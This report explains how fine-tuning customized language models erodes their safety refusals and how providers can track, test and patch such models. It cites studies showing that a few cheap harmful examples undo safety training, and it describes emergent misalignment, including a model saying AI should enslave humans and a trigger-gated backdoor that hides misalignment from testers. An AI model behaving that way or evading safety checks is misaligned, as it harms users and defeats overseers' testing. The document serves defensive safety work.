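# Safety patches for customized AI models: repair, testing, release and upkeep

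## How customization weakens safety training, and what a patch is

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers called weights. Developers set those weights in two broad stages. They first train the model to predict very large amounts of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, including how people build bombs and run frauds. They then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, by showing it good answers and rewarding the answers people prefer. In customization, a base model is one fixed version of a model that has gone through both stages.

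Many organizations want a model for a narrow task, such as turning staff questions into database queries or summarizing calls in a house style. They usually get one by fine-tuning, which means training a base model further on their own examples. This report calls the organization the customer, the company that supplies the base model the provider, and the result a customized model. Fine-tuning often weakens the model's refusals of harmful requests, even when the examples are harmless. A safety patch is a change applied after fine-tuning to restore those refusals. The repair does not last, because customers fine-tune again and providers replace their base models.

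### Two forms of fine-tuning

Each training example pairs a request with the answer the customer wants. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to make those answers more probable. It does this by lowering the loss, which is the average of −log p(answer | request) over only the customer's examples. If no example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, the loss does not go up when the model stops refusing.

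In full fine-tuning every weight can move. The customized model is then as large as the base model, and the host has to store a complete copy for each customer. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper form that freezes the base weights and trains a small addition to them. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers (matrices). For a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, LoRA uses

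W = W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is much smaller than d or k. Take a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 16: W₀ holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 131,000. B starts at zero, so the customized model is identical to the base model when training begins. The trained pairs of small matrices make up the adapter.

For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the storage needed per customized model from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customized versions then need about 354 gigabytes, against 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. A host can keep the adapter separate from the base weights, or merge it into them and later subtract BA to get W₀ back. A stored adapter helps anyone who wants to patch the model later, because it records exactly what the customer's training changed. After full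 fine-tuning, getting that record requires subtracting the base weights from the customized ones, which is possible only if someone kept the right version of the base.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that customizing a model can weaken its safety training. Their later brief, Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), summarizes the findings. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20, undid much of its safety training. Fine-tuning on popular harmless datasets also weakened it, though by less.

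Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, give before-and-after figures for the kinds of jobs customers actually have. They fine-tuned three small open models on database queries in the SQL language, on school maths problems and on dialogue summaries, and separately on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, and an automatic classifier judged the answers. The harmful response rate is the share of such requests that a model answers instead of refusing, here in per cent:

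| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.5 | 23.6 | 12.1 |
| Maths problems | 7.6 | 29.4 | 14.5 |
| SQL queries | 18.5 | 34.5 | 27.0 |
| Dialogue summaries | 30.9 | 45.2 | 33.9 |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5 | 98.5 | 98.8 |

For Llama, this means 5 harmful answers out of 330 before fine-tuning and 102 after training on dialogue summaries. Meanwhile, its score on the SQL task, which measures word overlap with the correct query, rose from 26.4 to 98.3. A customer who tests only the task will see the improvement but miss the increase in harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a larger commercial model, through OpenAI's own service, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 0 to 12.4% after SQL training. Adding a few harmful examples to a harmless dataset does nearly as much damage as training on the harmful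 examples alone. When Zhang and colleagues mixed the 100 harmful examples into the maths problems, Llama's rate of harmful answers reached 93.6%.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on harmless data to make 138 versions, and the rate varied widely among them. Their Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.7%. It reached 34 to 59% after LoRA training on 1,600 examples of general instructions and answers, depending on the dataset and the run, and 54 to 84% after full fine-tuning on the same kinds of data. After training on maths or medical exam questions, it stayed low, at 0.3 to 1.4%. Zhang and colleagues found a higher rate after maths, 7.6%, but the two groups used different training recipes, test requests and judges. Training on maths is not reliably safe, though, because Cao and Lyu's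 maths data raised the rate by 23 to 35 points in another model, OLMo 2 13B.

Chance also affects the results. Cao and colleagues repeated each run with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, and the three results differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Zhang and colleagues report one figure per setting and do not state whether they trained all the weights or an adapter. The gap between 18.5% for SQL and 30.9% for summaries is therefore weak evidence that training on summaries is more dangerous. There is much stronger evidence that harmless training raises the rate, which rose by at least 10 points in 84 of the 138 fine-tuned versions.

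Screening the training data may remove the worst cases, but it does not look like a substitute for testing the finished model. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier work showing that training on harmless examples that resemble harmful ones inside the model degrades safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared such troublesome subsets with random ones and with the least troublesome ones, and found that all of them broke safety to a similar degree. In its experiments, 100 harmless examples were enough to raise the harmful response rate to as much as 85.7%.

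### Why the refusals go

Fine-tuned models that answer harmful requests still seem to recognize them as harmful. Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each base model, then applied it unchanged to every fine-tuned version. At the last token of the request, the probe separated the two kinds as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that answered 92% of harmful requests. The separation weakened a few tokens later, at the end of the formatting that marks the start of the model's turn, where the model computes the first word of its answer. There, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the versions that still refused.

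So the model keeps the distinction, but the link between the distinction and a refusal weakens. Guo and colleagues reach a similar view using a different method. In their fine-tuned model, the internal signal for a refusal still rose through the layers, but the signal for a compliant answer rose earlier and ended higher. Starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut the harmful response rate by 50% without changing the weights.

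This fits two older explanations cited in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026). One is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, and the other is that its effects are stored in a small part of the weights. Training on general instructions repeatedly reinforces opening with a helpful reply, which might be why such data do more harm than maths problems. Cao and colleagues leave that question open and make no causal claim from their probes.

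The two teams also located the change in different parts of the model. Guo and colleagues copied activations between the safe and the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time, and found that the final layer was the main cause of the switch from refusing to complying. Cao and colleagues saw their two groups of models diverge much earlier, between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers. A repair that modifies only the last layers may therefore miss part of the change.

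LoRA gives some protection because it limits how far the weights can drift. Guo and colleagues found that this protection holds for small datasets but weakens as the customer adds data. All this work concerns supervised fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies the right answers. Providers now sell other kinds of fine-tuning too. In February 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, extended its reinforcement fine-tuning service to open-weight models. Cao and colleagues did not test this method, in which the model learns from feedback on several possible answers.

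### What a patch is

If the weakness lies in a fairly small part of the weights, a fairly small change might correct it. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, write the result as a sum, and the notation is useful well beyond their own method:

deployed weights = base weights + customer's change + patch

The customer's change is the difference between the fine-tuned weights and the base model's weights. If the customer used LoRA, this is the product BA for each matrix. The patch is another set of numbers of the same shape, and it may be an adapter even when the customer's change is not. Some repair methods multiply the patch by a strength, written λ, before adding it. Returning λ to 0 restores the unpatched model, which is called a rollback. Li and colleagues describe the usual difficulty with choosing λ, which is that a weak repair leaves harmful answers in place, while a strong one starts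 to reduce performance on the customer's task.

All three terms in the sum refer to one fixed version of the base model. If the provider releases a new version, the customer's existing change and patch will both have been computed against the old weights. Adding changes to the weights also doesn't simply add their effects on behaviour. A patch's success on one customer's model is therefore only indirect evidence that it will work on another's, where it is added to different weights. Some methods nevertheless build one patch per base model and reuse it for every customer, while others run a short repair on each customized model.

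A provider can also leave the weights alone, which makes the patch term zero, and repair the model's behavior through the software around it. For instance, the provider can filter the model's answers or add a standing instruction to its input.

### Who can change what

Which of these terms a company can alter depends on who holds the weights. There are three common arrangements.

**The provider trains and hosts.** The customer uploads examples and picks a few settings, such as the number of passes through the data. The provider runs the training, keeps the weights and serves the model over the internet. It can change every term in the sum, and it can patch all its customers' models without any action from them. The customer can change its data, its prompts and the checks it runs on inputs and outputs. It cannot inspect the patch, and it can decline the patch only if the provider offers that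 choice. OpenAI has run a self-serve version of this arrangement but is closing it to new training jobs. Stanford HAI argues that fine-tuning access makes closed models nearly as risky as open ones, so keeping the weights private gives less protection than it might seem to.

When a cloud company hosts the customized model, the company that runs the training did not develop the base model. Microsoft offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Amazon's Bedrock service offers it for models from several developers. The cloud company can add a patch. The developer knows most about the original safety training but may have neither the customer's changes to the model nor the data used to make them. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* states that Amazon manages and stores the custom models, does not pass the training data to third parties, and does not keep those data once the job ends. This helps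 keep the data confidential, but a host that wants to check whether a patch has harmed the customer's task must ask the customer for test cases. A customer can also encrypt the model with its own key and withdraw the key at any time, after which Amazon can no longer access the model to run or repair it.

**The customer holds the weights.** The customer downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it and runs it on machines it controls. The provider can publish a patch but cannot install it or know who needs it. The customer can change any part of the model, and can leave the patch out or fine-tune again after applying it.

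Some cases fall in between. A customer can fine-tune an open model elsewhere and then upload the result to Bedrock, as AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* describes. Amazon then serves weights it had no part in training. It would have to find out which version the customer started from before it could separate the customer's change from the base model.

### Patching as maintenance

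Software companies and their customers have done this kind of work for decades. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (SP 800-40 Revision 4), Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) define patching as applying a change to installed software to correct a security or functional problem or to add a capability. They treat it as preventive maintenance and a normal cost of doing business, like servicing a company's vehicles.

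Their life cycle carries over to customized models with little alteration. An organization should:

- know which of its systems a new weakness affects, which requires an up-to-date inventory
- plan a response according to the risk
- prepare the patch, which includes confirming that it is authentic and testing it
- install it, and resolve any problems that follow
- verify that it has taken effect
- monitor that it stays in place.

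The last step matters more for models than it might for ordinary software, because a customer who fine-tunes a patched model could accidentally weaken its refusals again.

Souppaya and Scarfone warn that a patch can create a new security problem while it fixes the old one, and that the organization sometimes has to uninstall it. Testing first lowers the risk of disruption but leaves the weakness open for longer, and it may still miss problems. Patching is also only one possible response. An organization can accept a risk, share it with another party, or avoid it by withdrawing the system. Accepting a higher harmful response rate might be reasonable for a model that only writes SQL for a dozen trusted analysts, but it would be harder to justify for the same model behind a public chat window.

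In two respects, though, a model patch differs from the software patches that the guide has in view.

A programmer can usually find the lines that a software patch changes and read them before and after, but an engineer can list every number in a patch to a model's weights without learning which answers will change. Even a small adapter adds BAx to the output of a layer for almost any input x, so it can affect requests that have nothing to do with safety. When Zhang and colleagues increased the strength of a correction past a certain point, the model began to refuse harmless requests, which is known as over-refusal. Software patches have side effects too, so the difference is one of degree and may be manageable. Li and colleagues report task accuracy within 1.7 percentage points of the unpatched model, but they tested only three tasks and two models. A provider with thousands of customers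 would also need to know how a patch affects the other tasks and models its customers use.

The other difference is that "safe" has no exact specification, whereas many software flaws have a definite test of whether the attacker's input gets through. In practice, a model counts as safe if it complies with few of the harmful requests on a chosen list, according to a chosen judge. Cao and colleagues used two language models as judges, and the two agreed on whether an answer complied in 98.7% of cases after LoRA training but in only 93.3% after full fine-tuning. At the lower rate, the judges would disagree on about 19 answers in a test of 288 requests.

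People can also disagree about what belongs on these lists. One of the harmful requests in the same study asks for the best tools for scraping email addresses, which some marketing departments would consider an ordinary question. The safety examples collected by Zhang and colleagues include a refusal to say whether someone should put their retirement savings into cryptocurrency. A bank may have fine-tuned its model to discuss that question, so a patch that restored the refusal would fail the bank's test even though it passed the provider's.

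## Finding the customized models that need a patch

Before a provider can repair anything, it needs a list of the models its customers have made, with enough detail about each to decide whether it needs a patch and which one. Souppaya and Scarfone's guide for ordinary software also starts with an up-to-date inventory. An inventory of customized models needs a few extra fields, because two models with the same base can behave quite differently.

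### What to record

| Record | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the base model | The provider cannot work out the customer's change, pick a matching patch or tell when the model will stop running |
| Parent, if the customer fine-tuned a model that was already customized | A repair to the parent never reaches the child |
| Training data (or where the customer keeps them) and settings | The customer cannot repeat the training on a newer base, and nobody can investigate why the refusals weakened |
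| Adapter, or the full customized weights | Nobody can add a patch to the weights or go back to the unpatched version |
| Standing instructions and input format | Testers examine a different set-up from the one users meet |
| Test results, with the date and version of the test | Nobody can tell whether a patch helped |
| Owner | No one can supply test cases for the task, approve the patch or receive a warning |
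| Use and users | The provider cannot decide which models to patch first |
| Copies and saved checkpoints | The provider patches one copy and misses the others |

Some of these fields are easy to fill in. Microsoft puts the base version and the training job number in each customized model's name, so a name might start with "gpt-4o-2024-08-06.ft-". The base version also determines how long the model can run, because OpenAI keeps a fine-tuned model available only until it retires the base. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and several others will shut down on 23 October 2026.

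Copies are harder to track. A training job on Microsoft's service can leave three deployable checkpoints, which are saved states of the model from different points in training. The customer can use any of them or fine-tune one further. Microsoft also lets customers copy a checkpoint to another region or subscription, then train and deploy the copy separately. Dormant models are easy to overlook too. Microsoft deletes a deployment after 15 days without use but keeps the underlying model, which the customer can redeploy at any time. If the provider lists only running models, it will miss the dormant ones, and they could be redeployed months later without the patch.

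The training settings should include the random seed, which Microsoft chooses at random if the customer doesn't specify one. The same seed and settings should reproduce the same model, with rare exceptions. A different seed can make a considerable difference, as Cao and colleagues showed in repeated runs.

Customers should keep their own copy of the test results. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, which customers used to test models, to become read-only on 31 October 2026 and shut down a month later. After the shutdown, a customer that had stored its only results there would have nothing to compare a patched model with.

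### How far public records go

Publicly shared models seldom come with records like these. The main place for sharing them is Hugging Face, a website where each model has a page with its files, a history of changes (called commits) and sometimes a written description called a model card. Castaño, Franch and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face*, collected data on more than 380,000 models and found 87,775 model cards, so roughly three in four models had none. The median model had three commits, and the median gap between commits was 27 minutes, so many developers seem to upload a model in one sitting and rarely return to it. Only 2.46% of 2.76 million commits were purely corrective, and that category includes typo fixes.

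Castaño, Franch and colleagues put 83.5% of the models in a low-maintenance group. That figure needs careful interpretation, because their method would have divided the models into two groups whatever the data looked like, and a finished model may not need any commits. The low-maintenance models are also less popular, averaging 241 downloads against 11,390 for the rest. Still, a provider looking for every descendant of a faulty base model would have to deal with them too.

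Named versions are rare. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 50,000 models but only about 1,200 releases. If a developer replaces the files under the same name, a customer who recorded only the name cannot later tell which weights their customized model started from. The commit identifier would show this, if the customer recorded it.

Many developers also keep their training code on GitHub and the finished weights on Hugging Face. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025), in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, compared the two sites for 325 families of models. Changes on GitHub took an average of 15.82 days to appear on Hugging Face. In the most common pattern (39.4% of cases), activity on the two sites hardly overlapped, often because one had become inactive. The study compared only the timing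 of changes, so the true gap may be wider. In one case, the developer of an Indonesian language model updated the GitHub code in the summer of 2020, including which base model it used. The Hugging Face page did not change for three months, and only a few of the updates ever reached it.

Records of training data are getting scarcer. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. The site's own data often didn't show what a model was derived from, so the researchers had to pay people to look this up for the most popular models. They also describe a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune or repackage other developers' models, each adding a step between the base model and the person using it.

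Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, came closest to the task a provider would face. They took 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged and tried to trace where each had come from and where it had gone. The scanner looks for unsafe files, such as those that can run hidden code on the computer that loads them. A model can pass that scan and still answer every harmful request, so the study doesn't show how many models have lost their refusals. But tracing those models would rely on the same records.

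Of the flagged models, 3,765 (22.2%) declared a parent. Developers may have trained some of the others from scratch, but where a developer left the parent out, it can't be traced. 136 of the flagged models had 419 known derivatives between them, and the scanner had flagged only 43 of those. The remaining 376 are not necessarily safe. One flagged text classifier had 24 derivatives. Four had moved to a safer file format, and most of the 24 had never been scanned. Nguyen and colleagues regard their measurements of exposure as a lower bound.

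A company that publishes a patch for an open-weight base model should expect to find only some of the customized models that need it. A host that trains the customized models itself is much better placed to find them, because its systems can record each one when the training job runs.

### When to check, and what providers check already

A provider should test a customized model when its fine-tuning finishes, when someone reports a bad answer, and when the customer wants to use it for something new. A new use requires a test even if the weights haven't changed, for instance when the customer connects an internal SQL tool to a public website. A model that is fine-tuned again also needs a new test, regardless of how the earlier version scored.

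OpenAI and Microsoft both run an automatic check at the end of training. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes tests in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm, sexual content and advice on committing crimes. Each category has a fixed pass mark, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many of its answers fail in any category. The customer can see which categories failed.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, describes two checks. The service screens the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds too much. After training, it runs simulated conversations with the model and checks the answers for the same four kinds of content. Customers cannot change the limits. Microsoft keeps only the verdict, deployable or not deployable, so a customer whose model passed has no earlier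 rate of harmful answers to compare with the rate after a patch.

These checks probably stop the worst models but are less likely to catch a moderate loss of refusals. Neither document gives the pass marks or the number of test requests. Both describe a fixed limit, whereas a comparison with the base model would show how much the training had changed the model. Zhang, He and colleagues were able to use the GPT-4.1 model they had weakened with SQL training, so if OpenAI's check was in force at the time, the model passed it.

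Customers may not examine a model before people start using it. Microsoft offers the option to deploy an OpenAI model automatically once training succeeds, so the built-in check could be the only one. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations to make sure the model suits its purpose.

The safety checks change over time. In October 2025, a customer reported in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, that a dataset that had earlier produced a passing model now produced a failing one with the same seed and settings. According to the reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. A later thread on the forum mentions a check with "refusals_v3" in its name, which suggests that OpenAI numbers its versions. Without the check's version and date, the owner of a failing model cannot tell whether the model got worse or the test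 got stricter.

Safety results also depend on how the tester runs the model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two base models. Measured safety shifted, often substantially, with the training seed, the training data and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Two teams testing the same model at different temperatures could get different results, so the temperature belongs in the test record.

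OpenAI's fine-tuning customers will soon have to do more of their own safety testing. OpenAI will accept no new training jobs from 6 January 2027, although existing models will run until their base models are retired. OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company runs checks on all fine-tuned models, but its fine-tuning guide describes a test only at the end of a training job. Customers who want to know how their models do on a newer test should plan to run it themselves.

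### What a refusal test can miss

Counting how many harmful requests a model answers works well for detecting the damage described so far. But it can miss a different problem called emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes how the model behaves on unrelated tasks.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The original GPT-4o rarely wrote such code, while the fine-tuned version, according to Nature Asia's press summary, did so more than 80% of the time. Betley and colleagues then asked both versions selected questions unrelated to programming. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of them, and the original gave none. Because the questions were selected, the 20% is not an estimate for everyday conversation. When asked for philosophical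 reflections, the fine-tuned model sometimes replied that AI should enslave humans, and it answered other questions with harmful or violent advice. The effect also appeared in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

A list of harmful requests contains no innocent questions, so it would miss a model that answers them badly. Counting refusals would also miss this fault, because the right response to an innocent question is a decent answer. Screening the training data might not help either, because insecure code does not fall under violence, sexual content, hate or self-harm.

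The customer's own test could miss it too. OpenAI suggests setting aside part of the training data to evaluate the finished model. If the training data are full of insecure code, the part set aside will be too, and a model that has learned to write insecure code will score well. A company that fine-tunes a model on years of its own unreviewed code might have this problem without knowing it. It is less clear whether ordinary bad code would have the same effect as examples collected for an experiment.

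A test built for the customer's field would be more likely to catch the problem. In this case, running a security scanner over code the model wrote would have shown faults going from rare to more than 80%, a much stronger signal than the 20% on general questions. A test for a bank might use questions about getting around identity checks, and one for a clinic might use questions about dangerous doses. The owner has to help write these questions, because the provider does not know the field and may never have seen the training data. The test should also include some open-ended, innocent questions. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* likewise argues for combining refusal tests with other measures of harmful content.

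The tester's choice of innocent questions also matters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment is broad but uneven, so only some questions expose it. They could predict a fine-tuned model's scores on the evaluation questions from the internal activations those questions produced in the model before narrow training. If that holds for customers' models, a provider could choose revealing questions once for each base model and reuse them.

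A model's misalignment can stay completely hidden outside certain contexts. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the earlier paper on the insecure-code experiments, some models were trained to write insecure code only when a particular trigger was present. They were misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know it would have found nothing wrong. Models trained to write insecure code for users who said they needed it for a computer security class did not become misaligned.

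Few customers will plant a trigger on purpose, but a fixed template that appears in every training example could conceivably act as one. Testing with the customer's real instructions and format takes little effort. Microsoft already tells customers to deploy a chat model with the same standing instructions they used in training, so testers should use those instructions too.

### Handling reports of failures

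Testing will not find everything, so users and customers need a way to report bad answers. The user of a customized model will usually complain to the customer, who has to pass the complaint to the model's host, and the host may have to pass it to the base model's developer. The customer, host and developer should each publish an address for private reports, because a public post gives anyone a working harmful request to try on similar models.

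A useful report includes:

- the full name of the model and the date
- the standing instructions, the exact input and the answer
- the temperature, if the person reporting knows it
- how many attempts it took to get the bad answer.

The last item helps because a model can give different answers to the same request, so a single refusal in the provider's test does not show that the report was wrong.

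Once the provider has reproduced the failure, it should send the same request to the base model and to a sample of other models made from it. If the base model also fails, every customer may be affected, and the provider should repair the base model. If only models with similar training data fail, the provider can use the inventory to find the rest of them. If only one model fails, that customer may need an individual repair.

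Sending out a warning is harder. Software developers have tools such as Dependabot and npm audit, which compare a program's components with published lists of flaws and alert the developer to a match. Nguyen and colleagues point out that nothing similar alerts someone who loads a flagged model. They propose machine-readable records of model flaws, which other sites and tools could pass from a model to its derivatives. A record for weakened refusals would also need to list the test that reveals them and the version of the patch that corrects them, because scanning the files would not show either.

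### An example with 1,000 models

Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 customized models, all adapters on the same version of one base model. The number is invented but plausible, since Microsoft said in February 2026 that hundreds of customers were using fine-tuned versions of just two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The provider sends each model 330 harmful requests, the number Zhang, He and colleagues used, and gets 330,000 responses. It fails any model that answers more than 5% of the requests (17 or more). Suppose 200 models fail.

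That share is also an assumption. Cao and colleagues saw a marked rise in more than half of their fine-tuned versions, but they chose their training data for an experiment, and that data may not resemble what customers use.

People cannot read 330,000 responses, so another model has to judge them. Cao and colleagues' judges disagreed between 1.3% and 6.7% of the time. At those rates, two judges would disagree on about 4,300 to 22,000 responses. The provider could limit human review to models close to the passing threshold, where a few disputed answers decide the result. The results for the 800 models that pass apply only to this test, and testing each model with 330 requests leaves some uncertainty about whether it should have passed.

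The provider then has to decide which of the 200 to repair first. The harmful response rate alone is a poor guide, because it takes no account of how often anyone asks the model for something harmful. A rough estimate is:

harmful answers per month = harmful requests per month × harmful response rate

Suppose one of the 200 models is a public help desk that receives 500 harmful requests a month and answers 6% of them, or 30. Another model writes SQL for a small team, receives two harmful requests a month and answers 30% of them, or 0.6. The help desk should come first, although it did much better on the test. This estimate is crude because real requests differ from test requests, and it can't be made for a new model, which has no traffic to count.

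Other measures of exposure, such as how often a model's name appears in public code, can mislead. The flagged model that Nguyen and colleagues found most often, with 976 references, was a dummy that developers use mainly for automatic software tests. The number of people who can reach a model, and whether they are strangers or staff, will usually be more informative.

The provider also has to judge how bad the answers are. One workable set of instructions for a weapon is more serious than thirty rude jokes, but there is no formula for weighing one kind of harm against the other. A simple approach is to group the failing models by the worst kind of answer they gave, then sort each group by the expected number of bad answers. A model that can act, for example by running the queries it writes or sending messages, should move up the list, because a bad answer may take effect before anyone reads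 it.

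## Repairing the weights of a customized model

The provider in the example above has 200 models to repair. Researchers have proposed several ways to repair a model by changing its weights, and in practice these differ mainly in what they require. RESTA requires an intentionally unsafe copy of the base model, and SafeLoRA requires the weights from before safety training. Retraining on a refusal requires the ability to train the customer's model further. TRACE requires some preparation for each base model but almost no work for each customer.

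### Adding a safety vector

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, proposed RESTA, a repair that consists of one addition. The steps are:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the base model on harmful questions with helpful answers, until it stops refusing.
2. Subtract the unsafe copy's weights from the base model's weights. The difference is the safety vector.
3. Multiply the safety vector by a strength λ and add it to the customized model.

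repaired weights = customized weights + λ × (base weights − unsafe copy's weights)

If harmful training pushes the weights in one direction, pushing them the opposite way should bring the refusals back. To find that direction, developers can train a copy of the safe model to be unsafe and subtract its weights from the original's. The unsafe copy is still helpful, so the difference is mostly the safety part. Subtracting the weights from before any safety training, which developers often publish, would leave both helpfulness and safety, because developers usually train a model for the two at the same time.

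Bhardwaj and colleagues used 100 harmful questions to make an unsafe copy of Llama 2 7B Chat. They fine-tuned the safe version on five harmless datasets (general instructions in three languages, code and maths) and repaired each fine-tuned model with λ = 0.5. On 550 harmful questions, the average harmful response rate fell from 33.6% to 13.2% for models trained with adapters, and from 22.2% to 4.7% for fully fine-tuned models. The base model's rate was 2.2%. The 100 questions came from the same 550, which could make the repair look more effective than it is. However, the rates also fell on a separate set of 196 questions, from 18.2% to 5.9% with adapters and from 10.6% to 1.5% with full fine-tuning. The repair reduced task scores by an average of 2.4% of their value with adapters and 0.5% with full fine-tuning.

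The repair was less complete in other languages. The safety vector came from English questions. When the researchers asked the harmful questions in Vietnamese, models trained with adapters still answered 27.4% of them after the repair, down from 53.6%. A provider with customers in several languages would need to test the repair in each one.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried setting a random 30% of the customer's change to zero and multiplying the rest by 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43, to compensate. This leaves less for the safety vector to counteract, and it lowered the adapter models' rate slightly further, to 12.2%. *LSSF* (2026) instead keeps only the low-rank part of the safety vector before adding it.

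### Why one strength does not suit every customer

Suppose only two weights in a model mattered, one for refusals and one for the customer's task. (Real models spread both over many weights.) Each weight is given as its difference from the base model's value. If the safety vector is (+1.0, −0.5), it strengthens refusals but also pulls the task weight back towards the base model's value.

Customer A trained for a long time on data that included some harmful examples, which changed the weights by (−1.6, +2.0). Customer B trained briefly on harmless summaries, which changed them by (−0.4, +0.8). We assume that a model refuses reliably if its refusal weight is no more than 0.2 below the base model's, and that it does its job well if it keeps at least 60% of the customer's change to the task weight.

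| Strength λ | A: refusal weight | A: task change kept | B: refusal weight | B: task change kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.6 | 100% | −0.4 | 100% |
| 0.5 | −1.1 | 88% | +0.1 | 69% |
| 1.0 | −0.6 | 75% | +0.6 | 38% |
| 1.5 | −0.1 | 63% | +1.1 | 6% |

Customer A needs λ between 1.4 and 1.6, and customer B needs it between 0.2 and 0.64. A compromise of 1.0 leaves A's model unsafe and ruins the performance of B's model on its task. At 1.5, the refusal weight of B's model is well above the base model's, so it could refuse harmless requests.

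The provider could choose a strength for each customer. It would then have to test several strengths on every model, using test cases from each customer to see how each strength affected performance on that customer's task.

### Trimming the customer's change

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, left out part of the customer's change instead of adding a patch to it. Their method needs no data and no training, only the weights from before and after the developer's safety training. For each layer, it computes

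V = base weights − weights before safety training

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying the customer's change by C keeps mainly the parts that lie along directions in which safety training moved the weights a long way. SafeLoRA then compares the change before and after this multiplication, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. If the similarity for a layer is below a threshold τ, the trimmed change replaces the original one. The other layers stay as they were.

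Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. With τ = 0.35, SafeLoRA trimmed seven layers, about 11% of the total. The harmful response rate fell from 45.5% to 8.8%, and the summary score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, fell from 50.7% to 49.8%. Llama 3 8B needed about 35% of its layers trimmed, and its harmful response rate fell from 20.6% to 10.3%. Trimming more layers generally reduced task performance more.

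In another test, the customer's data were about 50,000 harmless general instructions, and the share of answers counted as harmful fell from 86.7% to 6.7%. The 86.7% figure probably overstates the danger, because the researchers counted an answer as harmful if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. GPT-4 also judged those same answers and gave them an average harmfulness score of only 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 5.

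V also contains much more than safety, because developers teach a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation in the same stage of training. *CSULoRA* (2026) warns that a safety direction estimated this way may be noisy, incomplete or mixed with unrelated skills. If so, the trimming could remove things the customer wanted. *CSULoRA* shrinks the less safe-looking parts of an adapter gradually instead of discarding them.

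Safe Delta, which Ning Lu and colleagues published in 2025, belongs to the same family. Li and colleagues describe it as suppressing the safety-sensitive parts of the customer's change, and write the general form as

deployed weights = base weights + P₁(α) × customer's change + P₂(α) × patch

where P₁ and P₂ are matrices that filter the two changes and α sets the strength. Safe Delta steps in only when the customer's change strays far from the safe region, so a small but harmful change could get through.

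### Merging only the damaged layers

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, used SafeLoRA's similarity test to find the damaged layers but repaired them differently. They first trained a separate safe adapter on a public set of harmful requests with safe answers, trying between 100 and 2,500 examples and keeping the adapter with the lowest harmful response rate. A provider can reuse that adapter for every customer of the same base model. Wherever a layer fails the test, SafeMERGE blends the two:

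merged change = α × customer's change + (1 − α) × safe adapter's change

With α = 0.7, for example, a damaged layer keeps 70% of the customer's change and takes 30% of the safe adapter's.

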